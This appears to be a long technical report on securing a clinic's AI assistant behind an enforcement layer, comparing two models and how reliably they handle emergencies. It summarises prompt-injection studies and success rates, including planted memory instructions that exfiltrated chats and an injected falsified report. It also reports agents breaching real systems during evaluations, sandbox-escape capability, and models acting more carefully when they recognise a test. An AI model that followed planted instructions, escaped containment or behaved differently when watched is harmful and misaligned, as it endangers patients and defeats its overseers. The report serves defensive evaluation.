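Aljumaily and colleagues simulated missing rules by keeping each rule in their strictest layer with a fixed probability. They then tested the layer against a fully compromised model that tries every attack in their collection. The table gives the mean harm on their 0-to-10 scale, with and without a simulated human reviewer who sees the riskier actions.

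| Share of rules present | Layer alone | Layer and human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 3.21 | 2.17 |
| 40% | 5.32 | 4.43 |
| 20% | 7.60 | 6.80 |
| 0% | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Removing a fifth of the policy's rules more than doubles the harm. The reviewer helps most when the policy is nearly complete and makes little difference when most of the rules are missing. All of these figures are simulated, including the reviewer's performance. The figures for the complete policy also overstate how well it works, because the policy overlaps with the program that scores the attacks.

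The clinic can't work out its own risk from this table. If one of nine rules were missing, 89 per cent of them would remain, but the consequences would depend on which rule was missing. Without the quantity limit, a patient's own confirmation would be almost the only safeguard against an overdose, whereas the rule about medicines marked for review may affect only a handful of patients.

Patients complain when a policy fails to permit something reasonable, but nobody notices a missing prohibition until harm or a near miss occurs. A pharmacist who did not write the policy should therefore derive test cases from the hazard log and review a monthly sample of requests that the layer allowed.

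### The model cannot get round the layer

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a potential attacker of the layer, much as an operating system must cope with any request from a hostile program. The layer must not crash or misbehave whatever text it receives, and the model must not be able to write to anything the layer relies on. The paper describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a web page or document planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. If the clinic let its model save notes about a patient's preferences, the layer could not use those notes as evidence of consent.

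Whether a model can find and exploit a weakness depends on how capable it is, so this condition is harder to settle permanently than the other three. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduced a test of whether models can break out of a common kind of isolation, and Claude Mythos Preview has since saturated it.

Models have also broken into real systems during evaluations. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how agents in its internal evaluations, running with some model-level safeguards off, broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed that same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity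 tests*, July 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level of cyber capability, the level above High.

These events weaken any claim of isolation based only on a weaker model's failure to escape. An escape requires both an opening and a model able to find and use it. Suppose the clinic lets Model S make 500 independent attempts to reach the diary directly, and all of them fail. With 95 per cent confidence, its success rate under those conditions is below about 0.6 per cent. The result gives no such limit for Model L, because there may have been an opening that Model S lacked the skill to find or use.

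Keeping Model S doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker could use a stronger model to find the weakness and then hide the finished attack in a letter. Model S would only need to copy it into a tool call.

Evidence about how the clinic built the system carries over from one model to another much better than a record of failed attempts does. If the model's server has no network route to the diary and stores no password, a more capable model has nothing there to exploit unless it first breaks into something else.

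The clinic's assistant can also do far less than the agents in those incidents. An agent that can run commands on a computer and connect to a network can write programs, search for weaknesses and try again. The clinic's model can only fill in a slot number, an appointment number, a medicine code and a quantity, and write two pieces of free text, the alert to staff and the reply to the patient. The layer checks the form of the codes and numbers. The screens can show the free text as plain characters, with no active links or formatting, but a member of staff could still believe a false alert.

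*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the controls in the OpenAI incident did not cover shared services and indirect routes, so the incident doesn't show that containment is bound to fail. It adds that containment is especially hard to validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services. The clinic can avoid such services. A model with exceptional cyber skills might still find an error in the few hundred lines of code that read a tool call, so capability still matters, though the narrow interface makes it matter less.

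In the strongest test of those lines, testers bypass the product's model and send calls straight to the layer, as if an attacker had chosen every character. They use the most capable model they can lawfully obtain to help them look for errors, and also send very large numbers of random malformed calls. Since neither Model S nor Model L produces the calls, the results apply equally to both. In operation, a crash, a refused connection from the model's server or an unexplained change to the policy file would each be a warning sign.

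Staff may also use a coding assistant to maintain the layer. That assistant can edit files, so it poses a risk that the four tools do not. The clinic therefore requires a person to approve each change to the code or policy, from an account that the assistant cannot use.

### Writing the assumption for Model S and Model L

"The model is isolated" is too vague to test. For Model S, the clinic writes:

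*No program on the model's server can open a connection to any clinic system except the enforcement layer. The server holds no password for the diary or the prescription system, and nothing on it can change the layer's code, policy or records. The layer handles any text it receives from the server without allowing a call that the policy forbids.*

Model L runs on machines that the clinic can't inspect, so the wording has to be different:

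*The clinic receives only text from the supplier, and that text goes only to the enforcement layer and the patient's screen. The supplier has no account on any clinic system, and its service runs no tools on the clinic's behalf. The layer handles any text it receives without allowing a call that the policy forbids.*

The sentence about the supplier's tools is easy to forget. If a hosted service searches the web or runs code for its customers, it does so on the supplier's machines, and those actions never pass through the clinic's layer, even if a search query contains a patient's symptoms.

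| Evidence | Model S | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Connection attempts from the server itself, with administrator rights | Connection attempts from the clinic's program that calls the supplier |
| Software that the clinic has to trust | Origin and checksum of the model file; security updates for the serving program | Settings that show built-in tools are off; a contract that keeps them off |
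| Layer | Hostile calls sent directly to it | The same test results |
| Cyber capability | Any published evaluation of the open-weight model, plus what a stronger model could prepare for it | The developer's evaluation and cyber classification, with the safeguards in use at the time |
| What the clinic cannot check | Undiscovered flaws in the serving program | The supplier's own isolation and the staff who have access to it |

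Model S needs more security work from the clinic, because its server is in the building and its software has to be kept up to date. An attacker who took over that server could try to use it to reach the clinic's network. With Model L, the supplier does that work, and the clinic has to rely on documents as evidence of it. A break-in at the supplier could expose every message patients had sent there and let someone else write the model's replies. The layer would still refuse a cancellation that no patient had tapped, but it could not stop a false reply about chest pain.

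## How the same product behaves with weaker and stronger models

The enforcement layer applies the same rules to a call whichever model wrote it. Model S and Model L would still propose different calls and write different replies, so the clinic needs to know how much of the product's behaviour changes when only the model changes.

### Two sizes of one model behind the same layer

Besides their simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues ran their 13 tasks with two real models, the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The tools, the planted instructions and the checks stayed the same. Under each defence, each model went through 156 episodes with a planted instruction and 78 without. The table gives percentages, with the smaller model first.

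| Defence | Model proposes the attacker's call | Attack succeeds | Benign completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 / 86 | 66 / 86 | 50 / 99 |
| Warning in the instructions | 65 / 55 | 65 / 55 | 59 / 100 |
| Allow-list | 63 / 88 | 42 / 67 | 78 / 99 |
| Naive argument checks | 67 / 81 | 10 / 21 | 73 / 100 |
| Hardened argument checks | 67 / 81 | 9 / 22 | 68 / 95 |
| Task permissions | 64 / 84 | 1 / 8 | 71 / 99 |

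Task permissions are the strictest layer. With them in place, both models still proposed the attacker's calls about as often as before, but the layer let them through in only 2 of the smaller model's 156 episodes (1.3 per cent) and 12 of the larger model's (7.7 per cent). All 14 episodes came from a single task, in which the agent is allowed to write a status report and the planted text gets it to falsely describe a pressure reading as normal.

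If the episodes were spread evenly, each task had 12, and the larger model falsified the report in all 12 while the smaller one did so in two. The layer could not stop either model, because writing the report was permitted and no rule could check whether it was true. The policy therefore determined which attacks could succeed, and their success rate depended on the model.

Repeated attempts narrow the gap between the models. Aljumaily and colleagues treated attempts as independent and estimated from the measured success rates that an attacker with ten attempts and the best wording would succeed in about 8 per cent of tasks with either model. That is roughly the share made up by the one report task among the 13 tasks. A clinic that found Model S followed a planted instruction in one case out of six therefore couldn't count on that rate against someone who sends several letters.

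The instructions warned both models to ignore commands found in data. This reduced obedience to those commands from 86 to 55 per cent in the larger model, but the change from 67 to 65 per cent in the smaller one could easily be chance. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on the model in agents that work through a command line. Repeating a stronger warning after everything the agent read reduced average attack success over five models from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent on tasks chosen for their vulnerability. The same warning raised task completion by 42.4 percentage points in one Gemini model and lowered it by 16.9 in a Gemma model. The clinic can put a warning in its instructions, but it needs to test the effect again for each model.

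The two Qwen models are small, and the attacks on them were fixed texts. As in the simulation, the naive and hardened argument checks did about equally well against attackers who didn't disguise anything.

### Errors that nobody planted

Without any attack or defence, the larger model completed 99 per cent of the legitimate tasks and the smaller one 50 per cent. The smaller model took an unauthorised action in 40 per cent of its attack-free episodes, while the larger one never did. The strictest defence layer blocked those actions, which raised the smaller model's completion of legitimate tasks to 71 per cent. With only 78 episodes per defence, the true gain could be anywhere from 5 to 35 percentage points.

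For Model S, the clinic's layer may matter as much against ordinary mistakes as against attacks. A weak model can put the wrong number in a cancellation even without a malicious letter, which is how hazard H1 was first logged.

LeanGuard, the enforcement layer with machine-checked rules, gives a second comparison, on customer-service tasks without attackers. Sankar and colleagues ran 278 tasks with each of five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They replayed the unguarded runs against the policy and found that forbidden calls had taken effect in 10 tasks with the 0.8B model, 8 with the 2B model, and 3 or 4 with each larger model. These counts are minimums, because the replay couldn't establish whether a customer had consented.

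With the layer in place, no forbidden call ran with any of the five models. This follows from the design, since the layer passes on only the calls it has allowed, but it confirms that the code worked as intended with models of very different quality. Average task success was 70.9 per cent with the layer and 72.7 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain.

Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the agents had broken the benchmark's written policy, including parts that the formal rules leave out. It flagged about 15 per cent of the unguarded runs of the two smallest models and 5 to 8 per cent of those of the other models. The judge was the 27B model, which also graded its own runs, and an audit found that it sometimes ignored trusted records. The individual rates are therefore less reliable than the general pattern that smaller models make more errors.

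### A read-only policy with five models

In a separate test with attackers, the LeanGuard policy let agents read records but not change anything. Some attacks were in the user's message, and others were in data the agent read. Each cell shows the percentage without the layer, then with it.

| Model | Benign completion | Direct attacks that succeed | Attacks in data that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
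| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 20.2 → 10.3 | 46.7 → 3.3 | 3.1 → 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 31.9 → 11.3 | 53.1 → 3.4 | 11.6 → 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.8 → 11.7 | 71.6 → 7.5 | 27.4 → 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.4 → 12.8 | 74.4 → 11.0 | 37.0 → 4.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.9 → 18.1 | 40.3 → 3.7 | 28.3 → 4.5 |

Without the layer, the success rate of direct attacks rose with model size to 74.4 per cent at 9 billion parameters, then fell to 40.3 per cent at 27 billion. The largest model belongs to a later release than the other four, so its size or its training may explain the fall.

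The protection reduced benign completion over all five models from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. About half of the lost tasks were medical ones in which the policy refused to register the patient, after which little else could succeed. At the simulated phone company, where legitimate tasks rarely change a record, completion stayed at 75 per cent while direct attack success dropped from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. The loss therefore came from a policy that didn't fit the work. It was largest for the strongest model, which went from 74.9 to 18.1 per cent, and smaller for the 0.8B model, which completed fewer tasks to begin with. If the clinic tested its policy only with Model S, it could underestimate how much the same policy would reduce benign completion with Model L.

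Even under this policy, 289 attacks succeeded. The layer did not allow a call that changed a record in any of them, and in 158 it allowed no call at all. The harm was in the reply, for example a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. Direct attacks still succeeded in 21 to 37 per cent of cases for five kinds of medical attack, including getting the agent to ignore a patient's allergy. The clinic's hazard H4, a false statement sent to a patient, and the falsified pressure report are of the same kind.

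Neither study tested its layer with a leading developer's most capable model. The claim that the limits on actions would also hold for Model L is an inference from how such a layer works, and it depends on the assumptions about isolation that the clinic has already written down.

### Whether capability brings resistance to injection

Three larger studies compare models without such a layer, including models from the leading developers, and their results differ on whether more capable models are harder to hijack.

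The first was a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. An attack generally counted as a success only if it made the agent carry out a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user.

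Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for, so outside attackers would usually do worse. But 0.5 per cent is one success in 200 attempts, and on every model successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts. Several authors work for companies whose models were in the competition, but the models' names were hidden, so it is hard to see how this could have influenced the participants.

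Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and with 13 models it could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85 per cent, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 per cent on Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often on the more capable models, with rates of 0.5 per cent for Opus, 1.0 per cent for Sonnet and 1.3 per cent for Haiku.

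INFUSE, a study of command-line agents by Nguyen and colleagues, covers 19 models, 40 tasks and 56 planted attacks. The attack success rate averaged 19.6 per cent across 26,220 runs without a defence. Its correlation with models' scores on a general knowledge test was −0.28, slightly weaker than the correlation in the competition. The larger model resisted attacks better in the Llama and Gemma families but worse in Qwen2.5, where attack success was 20.9 per cent at 14 billion parameters and 25.7 per cent at 32 billion.

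GPT-5 was easier to hijack than the smaller GPT-5-Nano (26.3 against 8.4 per cent). It often treated a planted instruction as a required step, and carried out both the instruction and the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of the attacked runs. A user who checks only that the task is done would not notice the hijacking, whereas a weaker model that follows a planted instruction may drop the original task or fail at both.

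These rates are based on the judgments of GPT-4o-mini, one of the 19 language models under test. When Nguyen and colleagues compared its judgments with those of human reviewers on a sample that included many disputed cases, it had missed 24 of the 60 successful attacks. The lowest score, 3.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, needs particular care because a spending limit cut its runs short. A separate program that looked for traces of the attack gave the same model a rate of 11.4 per cent.

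In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 87 long tasks in simulated environments, using six wordings of the planted instruction. They checked the final state of the records with programs instead of a judge. The figures below are averages over the six wordings, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Benign completion under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
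| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 27% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 completed the most tasks and was also the easiest to hijack, while attacks succeeded least often against the weakest model. Mou and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more susceptible because they follow instructions better, including planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit that explanation, since it completed almost as many tasks as DeepSeek but was hijacked about half as often. The newer models from OpenAI and Google completed more tasks and resisted more attacks than the older ones, although attacks on them still often succeeded.

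The attack's wording mattered at least as much as the model. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time with the simplest wording, which was familiar from earlier benchmarks, and 59.1 per cent of the time with the most effective. If the supplier of Model L reports a result for one familiar wording, the clinic learns little about how the model handles others.

Mou and colleagues also trained two of the small models further, which separates the effect of capability from that of a model's origin better than comparing models from different companies. Training Qwen3-4B on successful examples of tool use raised its benign completion from 38 to 67 per cent and its attack success from 25 to 30 per cent. The same training made the 8B version better at its tasks and harder to hijack. When further training also penalised the models for following planted instructions, attack success was 23 per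 cent in the smaller model and 18 per cent in the larger, and completion rose in both.

Nguyen and colleagues saw a large effect from such training too. They compared two Llama models with their SecAlign versions, which Meta trained to ignore planted instructions. Attack success fell from 25.8 to 11.5 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model. Those attacks were fixed, whereas people in the competition adapted theirs to what they saw. Dziemian and colleagues counted the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model among the generally less robust ones there.

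The three studies are easier to reconcile if greater capability can either raise or lower a model's resistance to attack. An attack succeeds only if the model can carry out the planted instruction, so a very weak model looks resistant because it often fails to carry out instructions of any kind. In the LeanGuard test, only 3.1 per cent of attacks planted in data succeeded against the 0.8B model, but it also completed only a fifth of the legitimate tasks. Above that level of capability, resistance seems to depend mostly on how the developer trained the model. Dziemian and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, ranking a model's family and training above its raw capability.

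The clinic can't assume that Model L is harder or easier to hijack than Model S. It should read each model's attack success rate alongside that model's completion rate on benign tasks. It should also search for attacks on each model separately and then try each set on the other model, because a test set built only from attacks on the model that is easier to hijack would make the other look safe. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

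### When the tool is a command line

INFUSE also contains evidence that action limits can't be relied on in every product. Its agents had a single tool, which ran any command they wrote. Nguyen and colleagues put two kinds of gate in front of it. One followed Progent, which restricts tool calls to the minimum a task needs. The other used CaMeL's central principle and derived the permitted actions from the trusted request alone.

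Neither gate measurably reduced attack success for any of the five models. Attack success against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5 to 27.1 per cent with the Progent gate in place. The reduction in completed tasks differed from model to model.

| Model | No gate | CaMeL-style gate | Progent-style gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
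| Gemma-3-12B | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues limit this conclusion to their own adaptations, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and its quarantined model. The failure is likely due to the tool, which accepts free-form commands. One command can read a file, alter it and send it somewhere, and it can be written in many ways, so the gate has to determine from the text what the command would do. By contrast, the clinic's cancellation tool takes one appointment number, which the layer can look up.

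The finding that action limits hold across models therefore applies to narrow tools. The clinic might give Model L a general tool for querying and editing the diary, because a strong model could do more with it. The new tool would then remove much of the protection that the clinic had with Model S.

The software around a model affects how often attacks succeed, even when the model and the attack stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack in which the attack had succeeded, and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, which offer more structured tools. The attacks succeeded again in only 22.4 per cent of cases. A published attack success rate describes a model in a particular product, so the clinic can't assume the rate applies to its own assistant just because both use the same model.

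### Why a product needs a minimum capability

A layer can refuse a bad call, but the model still has to produce a good one. In the LeanGuard tests, agents received the reason for each refusal, but how well they could use it depended on the model. If a model can't use the explanation, the layer keeps refusing its calls and the patient is left waiting. The layer refused 276 different actions from the 0.8B model, which later completed 5 of them correctly. It refused 42 from the 4B model, which later completed 12. Some refused actions should never have gone ahead, so no model could have completed them all.

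Extra checks that rely on a weak model can reduce the share of benign tasks it completes. Aljumaily and colleagues added two defences to their strictest layer: marking untrusted text as data, and asking the agent's own model whether the text contained an attack. Completion of benign tasks fell from 71 to 44 per cent with the 1.5B model and stayed at about 100 per cent with the 7B model. Output that could not be parsed ended 13 per cent of the smaller model's attack episodes, compared with 1 per cent of the larger model's.

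An assistant that completes few tasks moves work and risk elsewhere, though it isn't dangerous in the way that one with too much authority is. At the clinic, failed requests go to the reception queue, which leaves staff less time for patients who phone about symptoms. Staff who see many requests fail may also press to loosen the rules, for example by dropping the confirmation before a prescription.

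The clinic can set a minimum completion rate based on how many failed requests its staff can handle. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that 3,000 of the 10,000 monthly messages ask for a booking, a cancellation or a prescription, and that reception can handle 300 failed requests a month at five minutes each, or 25 hours of work. The assistant must then complete at least 90 per cent of these requests behind the full enforcement layer. Model S completes 92 per cent and leaves 240 failed requests, while Model L completes 98 per cent and leaves 60, so both meet the minimum. A model that completed 71 per cent, like the smaller Qwen model behind its strictest layer, would leave 870 failed requests and more than 72 hours of work.

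This minimum depends on the product as much as on the model. The appointment buttons lower it because they leave the model less to infer. If the clinic removed the buttons to save patients a step, Model S might drop below 90 per cent while Model L stayed above it.

Emergencies need a separate minimum standard because they are not among the 3,000 requests and the redesigns do little to help with them. The clinic has to decide how many missed emergencies it could accept from any model, and record that number before it sees how Model S and Model L perform.

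## Measuring what still depends on the model

A limit on missed emergencies is easier to judge as a number of patients than as a percentage. A miss here is an emergency that the model fails to escalate, even if the word list would have caught it. The clinic receives 100 emergencies a month, or 1,200 a year, so a miss rate of 1 per cent means about twelve missed a year, and 0.1 per cent means about one. The clinic sets its limit at 1 per cent before it tests either model. All figures about the clinic in this section are illustrative.

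The safety case also has to justify the limit. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often evaluate AI systems against people or older software that nobody formally certified, so the justification becomes a comparison. If the clinic's receptionists miss 2 per cent of emergencies in the same kinds of message, the clinic can defend a limit of 1 per cent as an improvement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes a similar argument about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could lower the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often.

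### How many test cases a limit needs

If a model misses each emergency with probability *p*, independently of the others, it handles *n* in a row correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1 per cent, the chance of handling 299 in a row correctly is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. A model that misses 1 per cent or more would therefore pass a 299-case test without a miss at most one time in 20. This is what it means to say that 299 passes in a row support a miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

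For any limit *p*, the number of cases is the smallest whole number that satisfies

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound after *n* passes is roughly 3/*n*. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, the exact formula gives 2,995 cases.

If the test allows one miss, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one as well as the chance of none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

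| Misses in the test | Cases needed for a rate below 1% | Cases needed for a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

In the clinic's test of 1,000 emergency messages, Model L mishandled 4 and Model S mishandled 30. Model L's result supports a failure rate below about 0.9 per cent, which is just inside the limit. For Model S, the upper bound is about 4 per cent, which could mean nearly 50 missed emergencies a year.

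A test of only 299 cases would probably have failed Model L. If the model's true miss rate is 0.4 per cent, it has only a 30 per cent chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. The clinic might then rewrite the instructions and test again, but repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. A configuration that misses 1 per cent of cases has a one in 20 chance of passing a 299-case test. If the clinic tries ten such configurations, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. The clinic should adjust the instructions using one set of messages and keep a second set sealed for a single final test.

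### Similar cases count for less

The formula treats every test case as independent, but test writers often start from templates, such as "I've had [symptom] since [time], can I move my appointment?" If the model handles the sentence correctly with "a tight chest" and "this morning", it will probably handle it correctly with "last night" too.

Statisticians correct for this with a factor called the design effect. With *m* cases from each template and a correlation of ρ between the results within a template, *n* cases are worth

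*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that the result on one case tells the tester nothing about the others from its template, and a correlation of 1 means that they all pass or all fail together. Take 300 cases made from 30 templates, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 cases are worth about 55. If the model passes all of them, the result supports a miss rate below about 5 per cent, which would allow 60 missed emergencies a year instead of twelve.

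Writing more cases from the same templates barely helps. At this correlation, 30 templates can never provide more evidence than 60 independent cases, even with thousands of variations. The clinic needs more templates, and ideally 299 messages that share only the emergency.

A perfect score gives no estimate of the correlation, because there are no failures to compare. The clinic could use the spread of Model S's 30 misses over the templates as a first guess for Model L, although the two models may miss different messages. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes assessors who allow for dependence between tests and take the least favourable view that fits the evidence. It shows that a growing run of successes eventually reduces some of these assessors' confidence, since they can read it as the record of a system that isn't quite good enough.

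### Whether the test resembles real use

Bloomfield and Rushby consider even a failure rate of one in 1,000 hard to establish by testing. Testers have to draw cases at random from real use, reproduce the real environment and mark every answer correctly.

A random draw takes a long time when emergencies are rare. About one message in 100 describes an emergency, so somebody would have to read roughly 30,000 past messages to find 299, which would take 167 hours at 20 seconds each. Taking emergencies from the nurse's queue is quicker, but the queue leaves out the ones that nobody recognised, which are the most useful for the test.

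If staff write the test messages instead, they have to guess what share of emergencies will contain a listed symptom word. Suppose a model misses 0.1 per cent of emergencies that contain one and 3 per cent of those that don't. If a tenth of the test emergencies have no listed word, its measured miss rate is about 0.4 per cent. If the share among real patients is 30 per cent, the model will miss almost 1 per cent of their emergencies.

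Marking also introduces errors. In *CARE* (2026), two clinicians marked which important facts were missing from medical summaries. Their agreement was 0.85 on one set of records and 0.72 on another, where 1 is full agreement. Doctors may disagree in the same way about whether a vague message is an emergency. If the clinic's answer key is wrong for 1 per cent of 2,995 cases, about 30 results are unreliable, and the test can't support a claim of 0.1 per cent. Two clinicians should mark each message independently, and the clinic should report disputed messages separately.

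Testers can now run very large tests cheaply, but this does little about such errors. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and found that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, and that the main doubts had shifted to the test equipment and the marking.

Published medical questions make poor test cases because the developer may have trained the model on them, and a high score could come from memory. Model S is a fixed file, so messages that the clinic writes after downloading it can't have been in its training data. Testing Model L sends the messages to the supplier, who could use them to train the next version unless the contract forbids it.

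A model may also recognise a test and behave more carefully than it does with patients. Tidy sentences, a patient called "Test Test" or 300 emergencies in a row could reveal the test. A more capable model is likely to notice more of these clues, so the same score may be weaker evidence for Model L than for Model S. The clinic can send the cases through the live route, mixed in with ordinary past messages in the usual proportion. It can also compare miss rates on invented and real emergencies. If the model does much better on the invented ones, they are easier or recognisable as tests.

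### Attackers who can try again

The miss rate for H3 describes patients who want the assistant to understand them, not attackers who want it to fail and can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At *p* = 1 per cent, this is about 10 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after 100.

Suppose someone sends 100 letters intended to make the assistant state a false dose. To keep the chance that any of them succeeds below 5 per cent, the clinic would need each letter to have no more than about a 0.05 per cent chance of success. To support that figure by testing, it would have to try about 5,800 different attacks and see them all fail. Real attempts also aren't independent, because the same letter may fail every time and an attacker who sees the replies can improve the next one.

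Limiting the attempts is easier. The enforcement layer can, for example, accept at most five attachments per patient per day with either model. An attacker with one account would then need 20 days to send 100 letters, which gives staff time to notice.

### Why testing alone runs out

Testing many copies of a system at once would still take too long to measure a failure rate as low as an airliner's. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if the probability of failure in a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

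The clinic's assistant receives few emergencies, and each test case takes only seconds to run. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that systems with such infrequent inputs are much easier to test. The clinic is limited by its supply of realistic emergencies to test with. It receives 1,200 emergencies a year, so to show that the model misses fewer than one in ten years, it would have to show a miss rate below one in 12,000. That would take about 36,000 test cases without a miss, which is as many emergencies as the clinic receives in 30 years.

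Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper gives a formula for how long a failure-free run will last. After a period *t*₀ without failure, the chance of no failure for a further period *t* is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), so the chance that the run will last as long again is even. The formula also works with a count of emergencies instead of hours. After 299 passes, the clinic has a 75 per cent chance of getting through the next month without a miss, and a 20 per cent chance of getting through the next year without one.

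Fixing each failure as it appears has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the system's average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average at that point. Common faults show up early, and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. The clinic should expect the same when it adds instructions for each type of message that Model S misreads.

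Evidence from before the test can support a stronger claim, but that evidence has to be very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to claim, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that the median time to the next failure is a million hours. To make that claim, the observer essentially has to believe the figure before the test begins.

A supplier's past successes provide limited evidence that its next version will succeed. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the expected chance of another success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If four earlier versions of Model L all met the clinic's limit, the next would have a five in six chance of meeting it. This calculation assumes that the versions are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

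The tenfold gain from understanding a design applies to the enforcement layer but not to the model, and only if no failures are seen. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that, under some cautious starting beliefs, no amount of failure-free running is enough after a single failure. Nobody would start by believing that Model S or Model L has no faults, so the clinic has to rely mainly on the test results for H3.

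What people can establish depends on the system and the available evidence, so no single limit applies to every system. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. They recommend designs that make good evidence easier to collect.

### Factual errors in clinical summaries

The closest published evidence for H4, a false statement sent to a patient, comes mostly from models that summarise medical records for doctors. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) tested ten models on the records of 200 invented patients. The tasks included summarising each record and listing the patient's diagnoses. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine how much of the answer key a model found with how much of its own answer was correct. The diagnosis score gives more weight to severe conditions.

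| Model | Summary | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.3 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Seven doctors, on 13 patients | 0.05 | 0.66 |

The smallest model came last on both tasks, but size and reputation don't predict how the others rank. Opus 4.6 wrote the best summaries but came eighth on diagnoses. Even the best model's summaries missed about half of the relevant findings.

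The doctors' score of 0.05 for summaries is a reason to be cautious about the measure. The same doctors did about as well as the models on diagnoses, so the low score probably means that they write short summaries and leave out most of what the answer key lists. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in summaries of 200 real hospital stays. A checking model found support in the earlier notes for 65.4 per cent of the facts written by Llama-3.3-70B and 63.5 per cent of those written by Med42, a medical model of the same size, but only 18.8 per cent of those written by doctors. Doctors add decisions and plans that the notes don't contain, so an unsupported statement isn't necessarily wrong. Llama included 33 per cent of the doctors' supported facts, and Med42 included 43 per cent.

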